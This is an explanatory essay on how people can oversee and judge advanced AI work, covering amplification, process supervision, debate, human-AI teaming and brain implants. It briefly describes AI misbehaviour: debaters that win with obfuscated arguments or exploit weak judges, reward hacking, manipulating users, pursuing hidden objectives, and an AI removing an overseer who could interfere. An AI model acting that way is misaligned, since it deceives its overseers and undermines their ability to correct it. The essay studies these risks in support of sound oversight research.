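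Under her grant, the scientist has to approve only the chamber settings, though she might also require approval for the order. Two prompts in six weeks won't tire her, but the testers' poor start suggests that rarity alone won't make her read them. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a prompt show the operation, its target and details, the data involved and what led to the request. They also recommend that it let her approve once, narrow the permission, edit the details or refuse. The prompt for the order would show 20 plates, $300, the usual supplier and the copper test, and she could change 20 to 12. These are design recommendations, and Surapani and colleagues consider the right number of prompts an open research question. She needs no prompt about deleting the raw readings, because the fixed rule already forbids it.

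## Checking work the user could not have done

The scientist's grant limits what her agent can buy and touch, but she can't use it to decide whether to believe the agent's report that copper protected the long-lived plates. She could not have produced that explanation herself, so she can't check it by redoing the work.

### When checking is easier than solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A program such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof that its reader could never have written, and tests can show in minutes that code gives the right output for a thousand inputs. Theories, designs and strategies have no such procedure. A theory that fits every reading so far can fail on the next, and a bridge that passes every test can still fail under an untried load. Strategies may take longest to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners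 by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system, where each new piece of evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive.

Even a formal proof would answer only part of the scientist's question. Suppose the system proves that a copper film halves the corrosion rate under a standard set of equations for wet steel. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the equations, but not that her plates have such a film, that the equations describe her humidity chamber, or that halving the rate would account for the extra hours. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the question, as with OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. Tests are similarly limited, because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

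*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how a person can supervise them. She can demonstrate the easiest ones herself. There are others she can't do but can still judge, as someone who can't do a backflip can tell whether a robot has done one. In the hardest tasks, the results can have flaws too subtle for her to notice unless someone points them out, and the criticism may also be flawed. Explaining the plates is probably one of these, and researchers have proposed several ways to help a person judge such work.

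### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's method, iterated amplification, trains a system on hard questions by having a person combine its answers to easier ones:

1. The person takes a question that is too hard for her and thinks of easier questions that would help.
2. Copies of the current system answer them.
3. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the system to give that final answer directly.
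5. The process starts again with the improved system, so she can now ask harder subquestions.

At first the system's answers are useless and the person does everything. The system soon learns to copy her answers to simple questions, which lets her take on slightly harder ones with its help. If every question led to three subquestions, after ten rounds one answer could depend on 59,049 simple questions, though she would see only three subanswers at a time. Nobody has to write a rule for scoring answers, because the system learns what counts as good from how she combines the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues wanted this to replace proxies such as user satisfaction, which a system might raise by manipulating its users.

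Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small mathematical tasks. In one, the system had to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle many times. To find the item's place after 20 shuffles, the system can find its place after ten, then find where an item in that place goes after ten more. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program divided the questions, and the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

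The scientist could ask what differed about the long-lived batch, which of those differences could slow corrosion, and what each would imply for last year's plates. These are sensible questions, but they may miss an explanation that depends on two differences together. Suppose copper protects steel only when humidity fluctuates, and a faulty valve made it fluctuate during this batch's test. One copy of the system reports that copper made no difference to last year's plates, and another reports that fluctuating humidity made no difference either. Both reports are correct, but they lead her to rule out two factors that together explain the result. If there were 30 recorded differences, she could have the system try all 435 pairs, but that would bring back the problem of wide searches, since some pairs will fit the data by luck.

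Christiano and colleagues answer that a division only has to help a little, even if it is inefficient or incomplete, because the next round of training can build on any improvement. This seems reasonable for comparing transport systems, where separate estimates of cost and usefulness clearly help. It is less convincing when the separate answers lead toward a wrong conclusion. The trained system also drops the subquestions and may reach its answers in a completely different way, so she couldn't use the subquestions to trace how it arrived at an explanation.

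### Process supervision

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, argued that developers should supervise how a system reaches its results instead of relying on the results alone. They distinguished process-based systems, which follow steps that people can understand and review, from outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole for the final result. Most real systems fall in between.

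Reviewing an explanation's steps appeals to the scientist because it takes an afternoon, while testing the explanation takes 1,000 hours. Reviewing the steps also exposes some kinds of cheating, such as dropping odd readings to improve the fit.

Reviewers can still approve steps that are plausible and wrong, or approve correct steps that don't support the conclusion. Suppose the system reasons like this:

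1. The long-lived plates have copper on their surface.
2. Copper can form a film that keeps water away from steel.
3. The film slowed the corrosion, so these plates lasted longer.

Each step looks fine, but the technician cut every plate with a saw that leaves traces of copper, so the plates that failed have copper on them too. The system never compared the two batches, and a reviewer checking one step at a time can easily miss a missing one. Ratings of steps are also a proxy for sound reasoning, so training on them may teach a system to write steps that people like. And since a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, a reviewer can approve every written step without having seen everything that led to the conclusion.

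Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers could almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system on that measure. Its parts would then gradually stop doing the jobs their designers gave them, so a process-based system may not stay process-based if customers care mainly about results.

Working through the steps may have a more modest benefit for an individual user. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe support that helps people reason forward to a solution, which makes the solution easier to understand and verify. People who reason backward from a finished answer are more likely to rely on it too much. The scientist could therefore ask for help comparing the two batches before asking for an explanation, which would make her more likely to notice the copper on both.

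### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking two AI systems where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person didn't have to think of either point or hear everything about beaches, prices and weather, because each system picked the reply most likely to defeat the other. A debate can therefore be short even when the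 number of possible arguments is enormous.

Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to show how much debate could achieve. Suppose the judge can do a quick check, H. If she judges a single answer x, she can settle whether some x passes the check. If an opponent can reply with y, she can settle whether some x passes whatever y is, written ∃x ∀y H(x, y). Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to the question. With perfect debaters and enough turns, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a manageable amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

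For example, suppose two AI systems are debating how many primes there are below a million. One claims 78,500, when there are really 78,498. That system must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If its total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and its opponent points to that half. The first system then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After about 20 splits, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check without counting all the primes herself.

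Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are not perfect judges and no AI system is a perfect debater. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. The systems couldn't fake a pixel, and debate depends on having some evidence that the debaters can't fake.

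The scientist could have one system argue that copper protected the plates and another argue that a technician swapped the labels. The second might point out that plate 7 has a scratch in the delivery photograph, and that the records list the scratched plate in the other batch. She could check the photograph in a minute. But one side would win even if both explanations were wrong, so she might become more confident in an explanation that was only better than its rival.

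### When nobody can find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a more serious difficulty when they had people debate counterintuitive physics problems. A debater with the wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument that the other debater had no short way to rebut. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises this difficulty, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments.

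*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example involving a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows one of these claims is false but can't say which.

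Something similar could happen with the plates. The copper system might present a 400-step simulation of film growth. Its opponent can infer that the simulation is wrong, because the result contradicts last year's measurements, but it can't find the faulty step. When the scientist asks which step is wrong, the opponent can't answer, and the scientist may well decide that the copper system has won.

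*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had earlier addressed part of the problem by designing debates that an honest system can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which loses much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

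### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the single line of argument but gives the two systems different jobs. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check. The prover gets a larger reward when the estimate was further off, but loses if it picked the wrong direction.

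Suppose a dishonest prover offers 20 subclaims, all of which must be true for its conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 95 per cent chance of being true. It can still reject the conclusion, because it can be certain that one subclaim is false without identifying which. The prover then challenges one of the estimates as too low. If a person judges that subclaim directly, the prover gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so it gains nothing on average. Challenging the estimate as too high gains nothing either. The estimator therefore only has to be reasonably uncertain about where the flaw is, whereas the honest system in the older debate had to find it.

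Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove two things about the rewards. An honest prover with a suitable argument can expect at least a certain positive reward, however powerful the estimator is. And for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator, using only somewhat more computation, that ties the prover's average reward to how often its answers are right. If training works as intended, the prover will therefore answer nearly all questions correctly. The full result depends on these assumptions:

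- The prover can correctly answer every subquestion that its argument leads to.
- The argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims seldom change the conclusion.
- The person judges the final small claims correctly.
- Training comes close to a point where the prover has its best strategy against an estimator that always responds as well as it can.

An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance δ of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × δ, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Here ρ is 4, so if each study had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion would change at most 4 per cent of the time. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could overturn it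 every time, if a different step failed each time.

The theorem's assumptions have to hold very reliably. To guarantee that the prover is right more than 95 per cent of the time, with ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the first two assumptions can each fail on only about one question in 25,600. The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per step, which must therefore stay small.

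The protocol rejects a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable way to present it. This caution is usually good, but it could be a problem for the scientist. The protocol might accept an explanation supported by several separate observations but reject one that depends on a single decisive measurement, as new explanations often do at first. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. The guarantee is also an average over many questions. It concerns how training would shape a system and doesn't ensure that someone watching one debate will pick the right side.

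The proof is recent, and a July 2026 revision corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters that follow the rules can pursue a hidden objective, for example by disclosing information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

### People as judges

Early experiments with human judges had mixed results on whether debate helps. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about a long story. Longer debates did help in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the judges could ask questions and couldn't read the story. Any of these differences might explain the better result. In both cases the questions had known answers, and the debaters had read a story that the judge had seen only briefly or not at all.

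In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the scientist's, in which the debaters had no secret text and were simply more capable. They asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each question had one true and one false answer, and about half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one answer, in three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other participants had a single AI consultant that argued for one answer, sometimes the false one.

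| What people received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second and third rows were statistically significant. However, guessing would have been right half the time, so a single judge was still only moderately better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultant group, so its gain looks more impressive than its final score. Judges' confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right. Across all the judges who had seen debates, Carro and colleagues found that 61 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

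Voting helped more than discussion did. When groups talked after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63 per cent. The scientist might therefore do better to have several colleagues read the debate and vote separately than to have them discuss it.

Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence when they are all copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 per cent.

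Training with AI judges could add to these problems. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training by debate reduced reward hacking, and another in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. The people in their own study read debates between systems that had not been trained to persuade them, so the results may not hold for systems with extensive training in persuasion.

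### Help that people use well

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a simpler task that separated useful help from over-reliance more clearly. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. On 1,918 sentences, people working alone were right 75.1 per cent of the time, a majority vote of several people 80.6 per cent, and an AI fact-checker that could search the web 87.7 per cent.

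The AI fact-checker answered each question up to 50 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the human majority. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then gave different groups different kinds of AI help with these difficult sentences. The table separates cases where the AI's own verdict was right from those where it was wrong.

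| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts | About the same as with no help | About the same as with no help |

The full report helped people most when the AI was right, but people also followed it when the AI was wrong, so its overall benefit was not significant. Quotations without a verdict were the only help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Without a verdict, people may have had to think about the evidence themselves. The opposing reports did not mislead people, but they didn't help either. They were twice as long as any other kind of help, and some people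 may have ignored them. The debate also lasted only one turn, and the system was not trained to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

In a further round, a majority vote of people who saw the quotations was right on 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences. That raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, although people reviewed only about 15 per cent of the sentences. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the cut-off might work less well on new ones.

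By a third wave, practice had raised the accuracy of people working without help from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent across all the sentences. Quotations no longer gave people a significant advantage on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep adjusting the help as people's skills change.

The scientist can already ask for the photographs, raw readings and passages that bear on the copper explanation, and write down her own view before she reads the system's verdict. This takes longer than reading a conclusion, and if she did it for every minor claim, she would probably become as careless as people who answer too many approval prompts. She could save it for the claims that would change which test she runs. She should be more careful about copying the division of labour. A fact-checker's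 confidence was informative on sentences that people can look up, but a system could be consistently wrong about an anomaly that contradicts accepted theory.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI systems catch up with the experts who supply them. The scientist could still test her judgement on old cases, since her laboratory has presumably explained some odd batches before. She could have the system argue for the true explanation of each and for a false one, ask a colleague to hide which is which, and count how often she picks the false one. Her score would probably overstate how well she can judge the new plates, because both explanations of those may be wrong.

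## Close human steering, from text interfaces to brain implants

Debates and formal proofs help the scientist judge work a system has already finished. She could instead choose the work's direction every few sentences, so that no long chain of reasoning builds up before she looks at it. Some researchers want to do this with better text interfaces, while others want to connect the brain directly to the machine. Both groups hope the person will keep supplying the goals.

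### Steering a model without goals

The essay *Cyborgism* proposes a way to speed up AI alignment research without building agents. Kees and janus wrote it with base models in mind. These are language models trained only to predict text, so they continue whatever they receive, whether it is the start of a laboratory report or a ghost story.

This makes base models poor assistants. They drift off the subject, lose track of long documents and give very different results from one try to the next. Kees and janus see advantages in the same traits. A model with no stake in an argument can drop it and start again, and it can reason from a premise a person would dismiss as absurd. Wide variation also helps someone who generates many attempts and keeps only the best.

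The person supplies what the model lacks, mainly a goal and a sense of where the work is heading. Kees and janus call the pair a cyborg, as long as "the human is the only one steering". *the compleat cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the idea, describes it as using the model's general intelligence while people keep control of the dangerous part, its agency.

### Loom's tree of continuations

Their main example is Loom, an interface that janus built for writing with GPT-3. Ordinary chat produces one reply after another, but Loom keeps a tree of alternatives. The scientist might use it like this:

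1. She writes an opening, such as "These plates outlasted the theory's prediction, perhaps because".
2. The model writes eight continuations of about 100 words each. One suggests copper, one suggests swapped labels, several blame the humidity sensor, and one turns into an advertisement for paint.
3. She deletes the advertisement, opens the copper branch and asks for eight more continuations from the end of it.
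4. When the copper branch starts to contradict itself, she goes back to the first fork and follows the swapped labels instead. Both branches stay in the tree.

A user who writes one line and then chooses one of eight continuations at each of ten successive forks has selected one of 8^10 possible paths, or more than a billion. This explains janus's report of steering a text almost anywhere without typing a word. Users also learn how the model behaves by seeing how its continuations change with the preceding text.

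However, she can only choose from what the model offers. If copper protects steel only when humidity fluctuates, and no continuation mentions both copper and fluctuating humidity, she won't find the explanation unless she thinks of it and types it herself. She also picks each branch because it looks promising, so after ten forks she has selected for plausibility ten times.

Kees and janus admit that much of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal. janus wrote that GPT-3 had been too weak to help much directly with alignment research, but very useful for understanding models of its kind.

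### What changed when models became agents

The essay warned that further training, such as training on people's ratings, narrows what a model will write and makes it more goal-directed. It noted that ChatGPT tended to answer a question in much the same way each time. It didn't expect oracles to avoid the problem, because a good oracle also has to stay on task, break questions into parts and keep track of a long argument, and giving a model those abilities is much of the work of building an agent.

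Developers have since moved much further in that direction, and most people now use models trained this way, often as agents. Someone can still build a tree of continuations with one of these models, but the branches will probably be more alike, and each will reflect whatever the training rewarded. If all eight continuations flatter the scientist's favourite hypothesis, the scientist can't avoid the flattery by choosing among them.

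Agents have also become better at some of what the person was supposed to contribute. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could work on one research question for days, which a base model could not do. They were bad at deciding what to try next, so there is still a case for leaving that decision to people. The safety argument has weakened more, because it depended on the model having no aims of its own.

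### Who is steering

Even with a base model, the person may not do all the steering. One commenter argued that the essay's claim is false unless qualified, because the model also sets a direction as it writes, and characters in its text can appear to pursue goals. The essay answers that a base model never makes a worse prediction in order to push the text somewhere, though a footnote adds that it may use some of its capacity to anticipate later words. This is a reasonable answer about deliberate steering, but a model can also influence the result without deliberate steering. If six of the eight continuations blame the sensor, the scientist is more likely to investigate the sensor.

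Another commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to say whether a person still controls the cyborg she becomes part of. Someone who replied agreed that this was important but said the same question arises for any system with a person in the loop. *Cyborgism* lists a formal account of agency among the work still to do. A third commenter suspected that person and machine are most likely to fail by developing new goals that neither had at the start, rather than by struggling against each other.

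A user of a similar tool described losing the boundary between his own thoughts and the generated text, much as a video game player stops noticing the controller. A designer of such interfaces replied that this was partly the intention, and that seeing several continuations side by side helps because it makes each one look arbitrary. That may protect the scientist from believing the first thing she reads, but it wouldn't help much if she had forgotten which ideas were hers.

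Kees and janus raise the last objection to their own proposal. They expect that people will always be tempted to record how a person steers and then automate it. Each choice in Loom shows that somebody preferred one continuation to seven others, and developers can use such examples to train a model. As with the guided missile, the system becomes more useful as people give up the steering. Kees and janus recommend choosing projects where this trade-off is easy to see, staying vigilant and abandoning a project if the risk grows too great. That depends on people turning down an immediate saving to avoid an uncertain harm, and the essay doesn't explain what would make them do so.

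### How much faster the pair can go

Amdahl's law, which also features in Gwern's argument that tools tend to become agents, puts a number on that saving. If a person does a fraction h of the work at her old pace, and a machine does the rest k times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. If humans still do 20 per cent of the work, the whole job can go at most five times as fast.

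| Share of work that stays human | Machine 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the second row, making the machine ten times faster raises the overall speed to 3.6 times the original, and making it a hundred times faster raises it only to 4.8. Halving the human share to 10 per cent would help more, because it would raise the limit to ten.

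Close steering can also make the human's part of the work take longer. In the Loom example, the scientist reads 80 continuations, or 8,000 words, to produce a text of about 1,000 words. At 250 words a minute, the reading takes her 32 minutes. One commenter on the essay doubted that the approach would make research even 50 per cent faster. Another replied that nobody knows how far human-steered AI can go, even if agents eventually overtake it.

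A commenter pointed out that the same limit slows the damage a badly aimed cyborg can do, as long as the machine can't continue without the person. In some work, the slow part is something other than the person or the machine, such as the scientist's 1,000-hour tests.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Speed would matter less if a person and an AI system did better work together than either could alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguish augmentation, when a person does better with AI than without it, from synergy, when the pair does better than either alone. Their second analysis, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

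Both analyses measure effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation on average.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

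All four figures are statistically significant. On average, AI helped people, but leaving the task to either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, would have produced a better result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was fading. The 2026 analysis counts against that, but this result rests on only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

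The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the 2024 analysis, the pair gained when the person was the stronger partner (+0.46) and lost when the AI was (−0.54). One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

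Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Gutoreva and colleagues, in their paper on AI as part of the self, also separate how often people rely on AI from whether they rely on it in the right cases. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time on every case, while the AI is right 90 per cent of the time on half of the cases and 50 per cent on the other half. If she delegates half of the cases, the same amount each time, the pair will be right 80 per cent of the time if she picks the AI's good half, 70 per cent if she picks at random, and 60 per cent if she picks the bad half.

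In the 2024 analysis, the kind of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose between given options (−0.27) and somewhat better when they had to create something (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found that dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons.

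In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session and never learned the right answers. When people received explanations but not the answers, human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better partner alone (−0.31). When people received both, the pairs tended to do better than that partner (+0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and is very uncertain. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Even if feedback does help, the scientist would learn slowly from it, because each right answer takes her 1,000 hours.

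*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises a further difficulty for research: a person and an AI system may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature. The scientist and her system have both learned the theory that failed to predict the results on her plates.

Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about tools like Loom, because most of the experiments involved a single piece of advice rather than continuous steering. Both also leave out tasks that neither the person nor the AI can do alone. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis describes its findings about what helps as exploratory.

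Synergy may also be the wrong standard for someone who cares about control. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation can be the better measure where full automation would be unsafe or illegal, or where the AI does not share people's values. If the AI alone scored 73 per cent and the pair 69, it might be worth losing four points to be able to stop the AI. But a person who can't tell good advice from bad, as with the hotel reviews, may not provide much protection.

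### The proposal to merge

Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals into it, might reduce the time a person takes to steer an AI. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to help with AI alignment, and the writer Tim Urban made the longest case for this in a 2017 essay. The idea is that people should merge with AI so that they aren't left behind.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), looked for an account of how merging would make AI safe and could not find a clear one. Urban's essay could mean that thoughts pass between people and AI systems, or only that people think better with implants. niplav therefore worked through some possible versions:

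- A person's brain signals could show how much she values each outcome the AI is considering. But the brain may not store values separately from habits and plans, so there may be nothing clean to read.
- People with implants could do the long-term planning, leaving the AI only short-term tasks.
- A person could override the AI's choices directly. An AI that strongly pursued its own goal would then have a reason to get rid of her, or at least of her ability to interfere.

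niplav's main objection is that most of these proposals amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give feedback, inspect a model or tell it to stop, and an implant would let her do the same things sooner. If none of those things makes the AI safe, doing them faster won't help much.

The gain is also only a constant factor. If an implant makes a supervisor twice as fast, she loses the advantage once the AI becomes twice as fast. In the earlier example, where 20 per cent of the work is human, an implant that halved the time for that part would raise the maximum speed-up from fivefold to tenfold. That is substantial, but she would still be the bottleneck, and her employer would still have a reason to remove her.

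Implants could also give an AI a new way to influence the person. Long experience of manipulation through speech has given people some defence against it, but the brain has no comparable defence against hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. An interface that only reads from the brain avoids this danger, though an AI could still learn a lot about human psychology from it. niplav adds that a capable system could also influence the person through her screen, by shaping what she sees when she inspects the system.

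niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, and assumes that AI systems will be strict maximisers, which makes several of the objections stronger than they would be for today's models. The essay also gives reasons in favour. Implants could improve human thinking as writing did, teach scientists about the brain, or let an overseer follow an AI's reasoning closely enough to spot a bad plan as it formed. After weighing all this, niplav raised the estimated value of such research by a factor of about 1.5, but still preferred other approaches to alignment.

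The argument about constant factors applies to people who can already type. For people who can't move or speak, an interface can give them a way to communicate when they hardly had one before, and this use has made the most progress.

### What implants do in 2026

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay published by MIT, argues for AI in implants that doctors supervise. It groups them with pacemakers and cochlear implants, and prioritizes restoring lost abilities over enhancing healthy people. So even this sympathetic account describes something quite different from a merger of humans and AI.

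In one system reported in 2023, electrodes record brain activity as a person tries to speak. A neural network turns each 50 milliseconds of activity into probabilities for different speech sounds, and a language model turns those into sentences. The system produced 62 words a minute, whereas most people with severe speech disorders use tools that produce 10 to 15. But 23.8 per cent of the system's words were wrong, or about 15 a minute.

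The electrodes record from areas that control movement, and the essay argues that they therefore leave private thoughts elsewhere in the brain untouched. Recording there protects the user's privacy better than it protects her control over what she says. When the signal is unclear, the language model fills in likely words, so an unusual remark may come out as a common one.

A copilot that helps people move things raises the same problem. *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (Kao, 2025) presents work from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on adding AI to a brain–computer interface. Such a copilot has to infer what the user intends, like the assistant in an assistance game. An invented example shows how a better score can hide a loss of control.

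Suppose a paralysed woman uses a robotic arm to pick up either a cup or a book. She wants the cup nine times out of ten, and the interface reads her signal correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the arm simply follows the signal, it is right 80 per cent of the time. A copilot that knows her habits also takes them into account. When the signal indicates the book, the probability that she really wants it is

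(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

The copilot therefore reaches for the cup regardless of the signal. It is now right 90 per cent of the time, but she can never get the book. If it waited for a second, independent reading that also indicated the book, the probability that she wants the book would rise to 64 per cent and the arm would reach for it. A measure of success would need to count her rare requests separately, because the average can improve even when those requests always fail.

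Some implants also act on the brain. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses, and adaptive versions adjust the pulses when they detect activity linked to symptoms. They can do this in less than 10 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve each adjustment. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that a system that keeps learning could drift away from the behaviour that doctors tested, and that stimulation can change mood. An attacker who broke into the wireless connection might be able to change the settings.

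The proposed safeguards resemble the scientist's grant for her copper test. The system may adjust the stimulation only within pre-approved ranges of voltage and frequency, and a doctor reviews anything outside them. Doctors can restore any earlier version of the software. Implants that read the brain would decode signals on the device and send out only the finished command, so a stolen message would reveal very little. These limits matter more than usual because a patient whose mood the device has altered may not be the best judge of whether it is working properly.

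### Treating AI as part of the self

Gutoreva and colleagues start from this closeness and propose "cognitive co-regulation" as an alternative to outside control. In this approach, the AI shows where its claims come from, indicates how uncertain it is, offers sources to compare, and prompts the person to check when the stakes are high.

Their main argument relies on a proposal called System 0. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 0 is what AI does before either begins, when it filters the information a person will see and frames her options. Ordinary oversight comes too late to catch this. With an approval prompt, for example, the scientist can review one experiment but can't see the experiments the system never suggested. Choosing branches in Loom has the same limitation.

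One objection is that good design can already keep people in charge, by choosing how much to automate and helping users trust the system only as far as it deserves. Gutoreva and colleagues reply that agents working through many steps can change the habits of thought that a supervisor would use to check them. If so, this is also a problem for co-regulation, which relies on the same supervisor's judgement. Someone who does not use the system, such as a colleague who reads the raw data, might be better able to notice that the supervisor's thinking has shifted.

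They suggest measuring the effect by comparing a person's conclusions with the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. The scientist's laboratory could try a simple version by having several colleagues each explain an old batch of plates, some after seeing the system's suggestion and some without it. If those who saw a wrong suggestion mostly repeated it, the system would be steering them, even if they typed the explanations themselves.

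Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and System 0 is still a theoretical proposal. They also say that claims based mainly on chatbots may not hold for agents that work over long periods, which weakens their reply about agents. They cite medical devices that read and respond to brain activity as evidence that co-regulation already works. But the safeguards proposed for adaptive stimulation include a fixed range that the device can't exceed and a doctor who can override it. Even a patient who regards such a device as part of herself may have good reason to want both safeguards.

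## How reliance changes the user's ability to stay in control

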